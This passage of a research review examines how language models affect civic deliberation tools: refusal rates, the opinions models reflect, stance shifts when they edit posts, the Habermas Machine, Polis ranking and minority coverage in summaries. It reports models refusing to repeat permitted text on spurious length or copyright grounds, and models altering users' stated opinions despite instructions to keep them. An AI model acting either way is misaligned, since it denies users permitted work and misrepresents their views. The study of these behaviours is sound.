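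Under the taxonomy, only 4% of the responses complied in part, so it doesn't show partial answers replacing refusals. The even-handedness results are more informative about contested opinions. The five models in those results refused between 1% and 10% of requests but added opposing views to between 27% and 42% of their answers. An opposing view is useful to a reader who wants to understand a dispute, but less welcome in a statement that a resident plans to submit under her own name.

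### How far do the results apply to a deliberation tool?

Nearly all of these studies test a model that writes something for one user, whereas a deliberation tool mostly uses its model to process other people's words. The exception is drafting help, for which the Facebook-post results are probably the best guide, although the models have changed since.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* is the closest test of whether models will process text on contested issues. In the summer of 2025, the study told models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, a task that requires no opinion or new writing. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1. At those rates, a tool would fail to process between 120 and 390 of every 10,000 contributions.

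The true number could be higher, because residents swear, exaggerate and quote slurs more than encyclopaedia editors do, or lower, because residents write short texts and length was the most common stated reason for refusing. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the length of the page, though the pages were within OpenAI's limits. Other refusals cited copyright, though Wikipedia's licence allows copying. Subject matter also led to refusals. GPT-5 repeated general and American articles on capital punishment but declined one about Indonesia because of graphic violence. The published rates undercount the losses because they exclude undisclosed failures to repeat the text.

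Processing many contributions at once may raise the risk of refusal. Suppose each statement has a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, and one trigger stops the whole request. A tool that sends statements one at a time would lose 1% of them, while 63% of requests would fail if the tool sent statements in batches of 100. None of these studies tested batches, so it is not known whether models behave this way. A model might instead skip the difficult statement and summarise the other 99.

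The political tests were also all in English, and most didn't tell the model who was asking or why. A host can tell the model that it is translating residents' statements for a city council, which might well reduce refusals, but these studies didn't measure that. The newest models they cover, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Because GPT and Grok scores changed so much between versions, even the 2026 figures may not apply to the model a host uses. The host should test that model with its own instructions and real contributions before residents depend on it.

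## Do language models change the opinions they help people express?

Language models often change the opinion in a text, even when instructed to preserve it. It is less clear whether they also change what people believe. Either effect matters in a deliberation. Even if a drafting assistant accepts a resident's request, the resident may submit a statement that doesn't quite match her opinion, and the other residents will respond to that statement.

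### Whose opinions do models reflect?

Early research looked at the opinions models give when the user hasn't supplied one. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it. Their similarity score depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale. If everyone surveyed picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0.

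On most topics, the nine models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models further trained on human feedback matched the public less well and moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine were a poor match for Mormons, widowed people and people over 65, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little. Even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion, so a host can't predict a model's leaning on one topic from its leaning on another.

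These models are long obsolete. Later work also tested which positions a model will argue for on request. *POW* (2025) placed positions on a map with an economic axis and a liberal-authoritarian axis. Most models started from the left-liberal corner and would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and liberal. Meta's Llama models covered more of the map with each version from Llama 2 to Llama 4, which covered about half of it.

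### Do models all make the same arguments?

If thousands of residents use the same few assistants, the range of arguments could narrow even if the assistants favour neither side. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

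Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Even pairs that expressed different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the uniformity. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether people would have varied more.

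Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compare models with human writers on political questions. They had five models answer the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, to which invited writers had contributed 1,039 short essays. A sixth model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. Ordinary residents would probably repeat each other more than these writers did, because editors presumably invited people who would disagree, but the gap is very large.

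Asking for variety helped, with each model then recovering between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models recovered 98% of the arguments made by several people, but only 68% of those made by one person. A host that asks a model to brainstorm seed statements is therefore most likely to miss minority positions.

The models' supporting reasons also varied less than people's. Among human essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the supporting reasons were unique. When Kim and colleagues gave each model a particular writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, only 18.4% of the model's supporting reasons were unique across writers. People tended to cite specific cases, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often gave general principles. In the consultation about the empty school, an assistant might replace the mother's sentence about her son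 doing homework in a bus station with one about children's need for stable housing. If other supporters got the same sentence, a Polis moderator could reject hers as a duplicate.

### Does an answer cover the reasonable views?

The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and an answer has Overton pluralism if it includes all of them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with 1,208 Americans on deliberation.io. Participants wrote their opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, much as Polis does. They counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

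The score is the share of views that an answer covers. Participants held six distinct views on gun control, for example, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33, even if two-thirds of participants held one of those two. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Combining the best answers from all eight would have raised the score only to 0.69.

The models didn't simply side with the majority. On a score that weighted each view by how many people held it, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have earned 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. This may be partly because people in a large group who agree on an issue still differ on whether a given answer represents them.

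An answer can seem neutral and still leave out most opinions, for example by taking a bland centrist position that offends nobody. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for how many views each model covered with ratings of political slant from another study, and found that the models people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer. They compared only seven models, so this could be chance.

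Coverage alone is also an incomplete measure, because a model could raise its coverage by listing every opinion imaginable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring validity as well, which is the share of the listed views that people actually hold. When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, only 48% to 60% of a model's main arguments substantially overlapped with anything a human writer had argued. A model asked for every side of the school debate might likewise invent positions that nobody in the city holds.

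In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), models covered fewer of the views in a real discussion once the user had revealed a belief. A resident who explains her position before asking what her neighbours might think could therefore get a narrower answer than one who only asks.

### What happens when a model edits a post

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models preserve an opinion in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave human texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. In one task, the model improved a tweet, and in the other, it drafted a post from a one-sentence argument. The instructions told the model to be clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning".

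The researchers built five classifiers for each topic to measure the opinion in a text. These compare the text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled as for or against, and together they produce a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before. The main analysis left out every edit that switched a text to the other side, because the researchers assumed a user would notice and reject it.

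The remaining edits still shifted the tweets' stances in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight Google model, moved tweets towards the "in favour" side on feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards the "against" side on atheism. Models from different companies showed broadly similar patterns, though a few shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

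The researchers also asked models to write a statement giving their own opinion on each topic. These stated opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias of the models' edits, so they explain only about a sixth of the variation in bias. Atheism was the clearest exception, because the models wrote favourably about it when asked directly but edited tweets against it. A host that checks a model's political leaning with a questionnaire could miss a bias that appears only in editing.

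An appendix includes edits that moved a text to the other side of an issue. The table shows the share of texts that ended up on the other side for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model tested. The gun control and death penalty figures come from the drafting task, and the rest come from edited tweets.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
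|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of an argument much less often than Gemma did, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts for it. On atheism, its few reversals mostly turned arguments for atheism into posts against it.

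Some reversals seem to happen because the model missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote it as a warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag for climate action. Other reversals may come from the models' cheerful tone. When a tweet asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, a Qwen model rewrote it as praise for experience.

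Tone could also distort the measurement, because the classifiers may score upbeat language as support. They classified 87% of the tweets correctly overall but only 82% of those on feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked for errors by telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views. The scores moved in the expected directions, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to political content, but this check doesn't rule out some effect of tone, and no people judged the edited posts.

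Refusals were rare by comparison. Models sometimes declined to edit human texts that contained hate speech or other offensive material. Eight of the nine models refused between 0.3% and 1.9% of requests to improve tweets, while gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused 8.9%. In the drafting task, no model refused more than 1.1%. These are shares of all requests, so the rates for offensive texts alone must have been higher.

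A platform's instructions to a model can also introduce bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the model Grok adds context to people's posts. They ran it on 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's claims supported the writer's side 35% of the time for posts in favour of abortion rights, compared with more than half the time for posts against. The researchers traced most of this gap to one of X's four guidelines, under which Grok should challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The researchers doubt that current EU law would prevent such biases.

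### Do writers correct the edits?

Classifiers can't show whether people would accept these edits. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

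Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet on 100-point scales, readers rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

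This appears to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models took a strong side less often than human writers (63% against 76% on yes-or-no questions). But Kim and colleagues gave their models only a question and let them choose a position, while Röttger and colleagues gave theirs a position to defend. An assistant may hedge when asked for its own opinion of the school plan but overstate a resident's opinion when she asks for help expressing it.

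AI also made the writers sound more alike. They seemed more hopeful, less angry, better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. This may help residents who get ignored because of how they write, but it removes clues about who is writing. A council that reads thirty polished objections may not realise that most came from people with little money or limited English.

Simple remedies failed. Warnings about distortion didn't make writers edit more. When the researchers told the models to preserve the writer's stance, the extra extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be chance. Generating several drafts and choosing the one software predicted to be closest to the writer's stance cut the extra extremity to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them sound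 less clear and confident. A vendor that optimises for satisfied users therefore has little reason to offer the more faithful version.

Other readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than human ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least distorted. So the edits affected readers' opinions, though only slightly after one reading.

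### How a small edit could move a whole group

People who read edited posts may change their minds and then write posts that a model edits again. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of social influence, by Friedkin and Johnsen, to estimate what this could do. Opinions again run from 0 to 1. The simplest version assumes that the AI changes every text by the same rule:

opinion shown = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

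The neutral point is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing. In each round, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they are shown:

new opinion = w × starting opinion + (1 − w) × average opinion shown

The weight w measures stubbornness. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 0.4, slightly against a proposal. Let the neutral point be 0.7 and m be 0.8. Without AI, these identical people would stay at 0.4. With AI, a text written at 0.4 appears as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46.

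| | Starting opinion has weight 0.5 | Starting opinion has weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one round | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| After two rounds | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After three rounds | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Where the group settles | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The group settles when another round would leave opinions unchanged. With a weight of 0.5, the settled opinion x satisfies x = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8x + 0.14), which gives 0.45. This total shift of 0.05 is slightly smaller than the 0.06 from a single edit. With a weight of 0.1, the group ends near 0.59, so it moves more than three times as far as a single edit would move it and goes from opposing the proposal to supporting it. For m = 0.8, the group moves further than a single edit whenever the weight is below about 0.44.

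Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with 60% of them using Gemma to edit posts. They estimated the editing rule from Gemma's edits in the first experiment. On abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI's edits favoured the slightly smaller one.

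These simulations model opinion change rather than measure it in real people. They reduce each opinion to one number and assume that people average the numbers they see, whatever the arguments. The simple version also assumes that everyone uses the same AI for every message. Nobody notices the AI's edits, leaves the conversation or hears about the issue elsewhere. The finding that writers rarely correct edits supports one of these assumptions, but the others are doubtful.

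The number of rounds matters most for a deliberation tool. If a resident submits only one statement to a city consultation, only the 0.06 applies, though it still affects what the council reads. Repeated exchanges, such as those in an online assembly that meets for several weeks, come closer to the conditions for amplification, especially if members arrive without firm opinions.

### Reflection or pressure?

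In an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), a language model suggested rephrasings to people during partisan discussions. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the suggestions improved mutual understanding and people's willingness to let opponents make their case (democratic reciprocity) without changing their views on policy.

This doesn't contradict the editing study, because Argyle and colleagues measured what people believed, while Tsirtsis and colleagues measured what the text conveyed. A resident can keep her opinion even if an assistant blurs it in her statement. Neighbours in the conversation may ask her what she meant, but a council that reads the statement in a report probably won't.

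José Ramón Enríquez's *Beyond argumentation* describes two preregistered experiments on whether AI can change people's positions by making them think. The experiments ran on deliberation.io, with 5,000 participants across both. The platform's Socratic chatbot asked people to state the arguments for their position and added no information. In the first experiment, on gun rules related to mental health, people with extreme positions who used the chatbot became more moderate than those who wrote reflections alone, had AI correct their grammar, or got AI help with managing emotions.

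The second experiment compared the chatbot with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, endorsed fewer extreme comments and gave more money across party lines. The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties had agreed most at the start. A month later, the evidence that the changes had lasted was mixed, and opinions on other issues had hardly moved.

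Several results suggest that people were reflecting. In the transcripts, they considered other perspectives more, though their arguments got no better. They also felt as much in control with the chatbot as in the other conditions. But the effect was concentrated among people who started with little confidence, were easily swayed by political leaders' cues, or rarely talked to members of the other party. This may be because they had the most left to think through or because they were the easiest to lead.

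Feeling in control is weak evidence that a model hasn't pressured someone, because people can fail to notice influence in either direction. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study often thought the AI version expressed their opinion better than their own words, even though it gave readers a different impression of them. Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people regarded those chatbots as unbiased.

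A better test is how the tool treats people who hold different positions. Enríquez and colleagues hold that AI violates a citizen's autonomy if it distorts the information she needs, limits her options without her knowledge, or pushes her towards a particular conclusion. A tool that asks the resident "Why should the waiting list come first?" is asking for a reason, while one that asks "Have you thought about how refugees would feel?" is hinting at the answer. Even the first question becomes pressure if supporters of refugee housing never have to explain why newcomers shouldn't wait, or if the resident can't submit her statement until she has softened it.

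The aim of making opinions more moderate is open to dispute. An extreme position is only one far from the middle of a scale, and the middle may be wrong. A resident who starts out mildly uneasy about the school plan might think it over and decide to oppose it completely, which is as legitimate a result of reflection as moving towards compromise. A host that judges its chatbot by how many people it moves to the centre will count her as a failure, and may then change the questions until fewer people reach her conclusion.

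## Do AI summaries and consensus statements keep minority positions?

AI summaries usually keep something of a minority position but represent it less well than a common one. How much of it they keep depends on how the tool combines opinions. The tool can write one statement for the whole group, rank participants' own statements by how widely others agree with them, or choose several statements that each represent part of the group. All three methods use only the contributions that a moderator allowed, and an assistant may already have shifted the opinions expressed in them.

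### How the Habermas Machine picks a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "caucus mediator", a go-between who talks to each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

In their experiments, groups usually had five members, who did not talk to each other or read each other's opinions. Each member had five minutes to write up to 200 words on a question. The machine then ran its simulated election, in which a reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements and a voting rule picks the winners. Members ranked the leading candidates and criticised the favourite, and the machine then repeated the process with revised statements. Finally, members chose between the first winning statement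 and the revised one.

The voting rule strongly affects what happens to a minority. Suppose five residents discuss whether to house refugees in the empty school, with three in favour and two against. The table shows how much each side would like three candidate statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Candidate statement | Three supporters | Two opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The school should house refugees." | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
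| "The school should house refugees and some people from the waiting list." | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| "The school should go to people on the waiting list." | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |

The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and picks the one that beats every other. (If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares how strong the victories are.) Here the first statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although the opponents dislike it intensely and everyone could have lived with the second, a compromise. The compromise would win if just one supporter of the first statement preferred it, so the opponents' influence depends on whether any supporter does.

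A rule that chose the highest average rating would pick the compromise, and so would a rule that maximized the least satisfied member's rating. The DeepMind team tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. But Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that such rules depend on one person's "7" meaning the same as another's, and that people can gain influence by exaggerating. They also point out that a host could change the voting rule to give a minority more say.

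A fair voting rule can't preserve a view that no candidate statement contains. The designers' only mechanism for making the candidates diverse was to stop the model from proposing the same text twice. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to explain their views or don't write in standard English.

### What the 2024 experiments found

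The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 439 people worked in 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as a mediator. These mediators had training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the Habermas Machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

This doesn't mean that the machine represents minorities better than a person would. The human mediators were amateurs, and they had no round of critiques in which to improve their statements. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

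To measure the minority's influence directly, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and group statements into embeddings. For each question, they drew a line through the embedding space from "disagree" to "agree" and recorded where each text fell on it. They then estimated the weight w that best fitted this equation:

position of statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

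In the experiments, the people on the less popular side made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29, equal to their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36. If the minority is at 0 and the majority at 1, these weights put the first statement at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, people in the minority criticise it, and the revision moves towards them.

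Across three sets of groups, participants also chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because they saw it last, so the researchers ran a test with another 245 participants in which some of the later statements used the critiques and others ignored them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

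This is the best evidence that an AI mediator can respond to dissent, but the weight measures only which way a statement leans. A vague statement that leans slightly towards the opponents could get the same score as one that sets out their reasons in full. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its author said they agreed or disagreed.

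A minority in a group of five is also only one or two people, so we can infer little from the result about a view that one resident in a hundred holds. The researchers had vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so they did not test the machine on the opinions that hosts find hardest to handle. The machine has no moderation of its own, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions may lead it to write a harmful statement.

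### Do minorities hold on to their opinions?

A minority position can also shrink because its holders change their minds. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous about which side to take rose from 22.8% before deliberation to 38.6% afterwards. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups came no closer to agreement.

Opinions moved towards the majority on balance, but minorities also won people over fairly often. In the discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority gained supporters 29% to 32% of the time, depending on the set of groups, and the minority 20% to 26% of the time.

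The clearest case comes from a virtual citizens' assembly, for which researchers recruited 200 people who resembled the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks. The share of participants who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% before deliberation to 51% afterwards, so a minority position became a narrow majority. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

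The machine could have pushed people towards a more welcoming asylum policy. To test for this kind of influence, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received statements leaning towards a proposal were more likely to move that way. They found no significant link, but the estimate pointed in that direction and was too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

### A thousand people instead of five

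Cities want AI mediation mainly for large groups, which these experiments did not include. The 2026 paper says that a system rewarded for endorsement might give a large crowd short, bland statements. It proposes dividing the crowd into small groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results.

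This would make the process easier to check, because residents could read the statements at every level and see where a point disappeared. But it could lose rare opinions. If 5% of residents hold a view and the host seats people at random, about 60 of the 100 tables will have nobody who holds it, about 31 will have one, and only about nine will have two or more. A lone dissenter has to get her point into the table's statement, and the point then has to survive two more rounds of merging with statements that mostly don't mention it. Nobody has yet tested how often a point would survive this.

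### Group-informed consensus in Polis

Polis doesn't need to write a statement, because it ranks the ones that participants wrote. After sorting people who voted alike into opinion groups, it gives each statement a score for group-informed consensus. The platform's developers set out the formula in 2021:

score = agreement in group A × agreement in group B × (the same for any further groups)

A group's agreement is the share of its votes on a statement that were "agree". Polis adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes, so a statement with two votes, both "agree", counts as 75% rather than 100%. The table leaves out this correction, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of votes, and assumes two groups of equal size.

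| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Average agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.27 |
| 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.095 |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but multiplying gives a higher score to the one that both groups moderately like. The third has the support of more than half the participants but scores barely a quarter as much as the first. If group A is the residents who think the waiting list should come first, their favourite statement will rank very low.

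The formula ignores how large the groups are, which gives a small group something like a veto. Suppose one group has 950 members, 90% of whom agree with a statement, and the other has 50 members, 10% of whom agree. Overall support is 86%, but the score is only 0.09. The small group can therefore keep the larger group's favourite statements off the top of the list, though it can't get its own favourites there. A host who used this ranking couldn't easily present the larger group's opinion as everyone's.

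Polis also lists the statements that most distinguish each group, which it finds by comparing agreement inside the group with agreement among everyone else. A statement with 95% support inside a group and 10% outside it gets a ratio of 9.5, while one with 60% support in both gets a ratio of 1. A view that is popular in only one group is therefore easy to find in the full Polis report, but it is lost when a host, a journalist or a language model passes on only the points of consensus.

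The 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, shows what such a selection would look like. According to Small and colleagues, national hot-button issues had deeply divided the town, and the organisers wanted to know whether residents would unite around common interests. Residents agreed on subjects such as traffic, development, internet access and public accountability. This helped local officials, but someone who read only about those subjects would not have learned what divided the town. A proper report on a Polis conversation takes dozens of hours of human analysis, so a busy host has good reason to stop at the consensus list.

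Neither list helps people who are too few to form an opinion group. Suppose 30 of 1,000 residents want to turn the school into a clinic but otherwise vote like the supporters of refugee housing. Polis will put them in the supporters' group. Their statement will have low agreement in both groups, so it will score badly for consensus and won't distinguish one group from the other. It will remain in the published data with its vote tally, but someone would have to look for it there.

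### Choosing a set of statements

A third approach, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023 as "generative social choice", produces a slate instead of one statement or ranking for everyone. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent the participants in proportion to their numbers. The main attraction of this approach is that mathematicians can prove in advance what it will do for a group of a given size. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) call these assurances "representation guarantees" in *HABERMOLT*.

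Suppose 100 residents have written down their opinions and the host wants five statements, so each should represent 20 people. The method asks a language model to write a statement that some group of 20 residents would all rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest rating in the group. It then assigns those residents to the statement and repeats the process with the remaining 80. After five rounds, every resident has been assigned to a statement.

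The guarantee covers any group of at least 20 residents who share an opinion. If there is a statement, on the slate or not, that all of them would rate at 6 out of 7 or better, then at least one of them will be assigned a statement that he also rates at 6 or better. The same holds for any other rating.

If 70 residents want refugees in the school, 20 want to give it to people on the waiting list and ten want a clinic, a slate of five statements is guaranteed to include one that suits at least one of the 20 that well. In practice, it will probably be a statement in favour of the waiting list. The majority can't vote it off the slate, though it could defeat it in a contest for a single winner. The ten who want a clinic have no guarantee, because they are fewer than 20. A slate of ten statements would cover them, and a slate of 100 would cover each resident individually, but a slate that long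 would save the council little time over reading the original contributions.

Promising a good statement to only one member of a group is a stronger guarantee than it sounds, because the promise applies to every large enough group. Suppose 40 people share an opinion and one of them has a statement he likes that much. The other 39 still form a group of more than 20, so at least one of them must have such a statement too.

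The mathematical proof assumes that the language model can write the best possible statement and correctly predict how every resident would rate it. Real models only approximate this. If a model fails to predict that opponents of refugee housing would reject a watered-down version of their view, it may put that version on the slate and assign them to it.

A host may still want a single statement, because a council can act on one more easily. *HABERMOLT* describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and compares ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something to draft from. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covered only ten deliberations and the judges were two language models.

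On the platform, differences between users' opinions can also be lost before any summary is written, and the slate then can't represent them. Agents that gave opinions without first interviewing their users on the topic wrote texts that were more alike than those based on interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without interviews began with the same four words.

### How well do ordinary AI summaries do?

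Most hosts will paste the contributions into a general language model and ask for a summary rather than use one of these systems. The largest test of this approach is DeliberationBank, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They asked Americans ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and whether to accept more refugees. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, giving 3,000 in total.

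Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a question and judged a summary of what others had said. They rated how well it represented their perspective and how informative and neutral it was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

People can't rate every summary against every opinion, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these judgements to predict the ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the number of opinions in the prompt rose from ten to about 100, then levelled off.

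To find out what happened to minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and the other asked how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

- **Self-reported:** people who answered "yes" when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States.
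- **Detected:** people whose text was unusual. Software compared the embedding of each answer with those of its nearest neighbours, within the same stance on tariffs or the same topic on AI. It then selected the most isolated tenth.

The table shows how much lower the minority's average score for representativeness was.

| | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
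| Detected minority | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random group, same size as the detected minority | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test for detected minorities on all ten original questions and found an average gap of about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups. A difference in group size alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The gap was roughly the same for all 18 models, so a host can't avoid the problem by switching from one to another.

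The gaps are consistent but not huge. On the researchers' scale, one point on the five-point questionnaire equals 0.125, so a gap of 0.08 is a little under two-thirds of a point and 0.036 is about a third. But the best and worst models differed by only 0.072 overall, so having an opinion that felt unusual could lower a participant's ratings about as much as having the worst model write the summary instead of the best.

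### Two minorities that barely overlap

The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. On each question, fewer than 10% of those in either group were in both. For tariffs, the published rates seem to imply that 18 out of 1,000 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues' examples suggest why. One person in the self-reported minority wasn't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data. Many others had written much the same, but this person thought it was a minority opinion. One person in the detected minority used AI for help with brewing kombucha. Nobody else had said that, but the writer hadn't thought of it as a minority opinion. The researchers think summaries neglect the first group because its members write less confidently or clearly, and the second because models focus on dominant patterns.

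Neither definition of a minority position quite means an opinion that few participants hold. People guessed how their opinion compared with the country's, not with the other 999 answers. The software looked for unusual reasoning within each side of the tariff debate, so it could select an unusual member of the larger side and miss a typical member of the smaller one. The study therefore shows that summaries underrepresent people who consider their opinion unusual or write something unusual, but it doesn't directly show how summaries represent the losing side of an argument, such as residents who oppose housing refugees in the school.

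The scores also come from DeliberationJudge, not from the people concerned. Its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though far better than those of the next best model (0.20). Its ranking of five summarising models matched the human ranking perfectly on informativeness but less closely on representativeness (a correlation of 0.60). If the judge has learned little about unusual opinions, it might underrate how well summaries cover them, which would exaggerate the gap. It might also give middling scores to all coverage of such opinions, which would hide part of the gap.

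The fourth version of the DeliberationBank study doesn't support the claim that a summary depends on the order in which the model reads the opinions. Some later papers cite the study for this claim, and its introduction still mentions "order bias". But its appendix reports how well two models represented opinions at each place in lists of 500 and 1,000, and the scores rose and fell without a consistent trend. On this evidence, participants who submit late have no reason to fear that the model will overlook them.

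### Should a deliberation aim for consensus?

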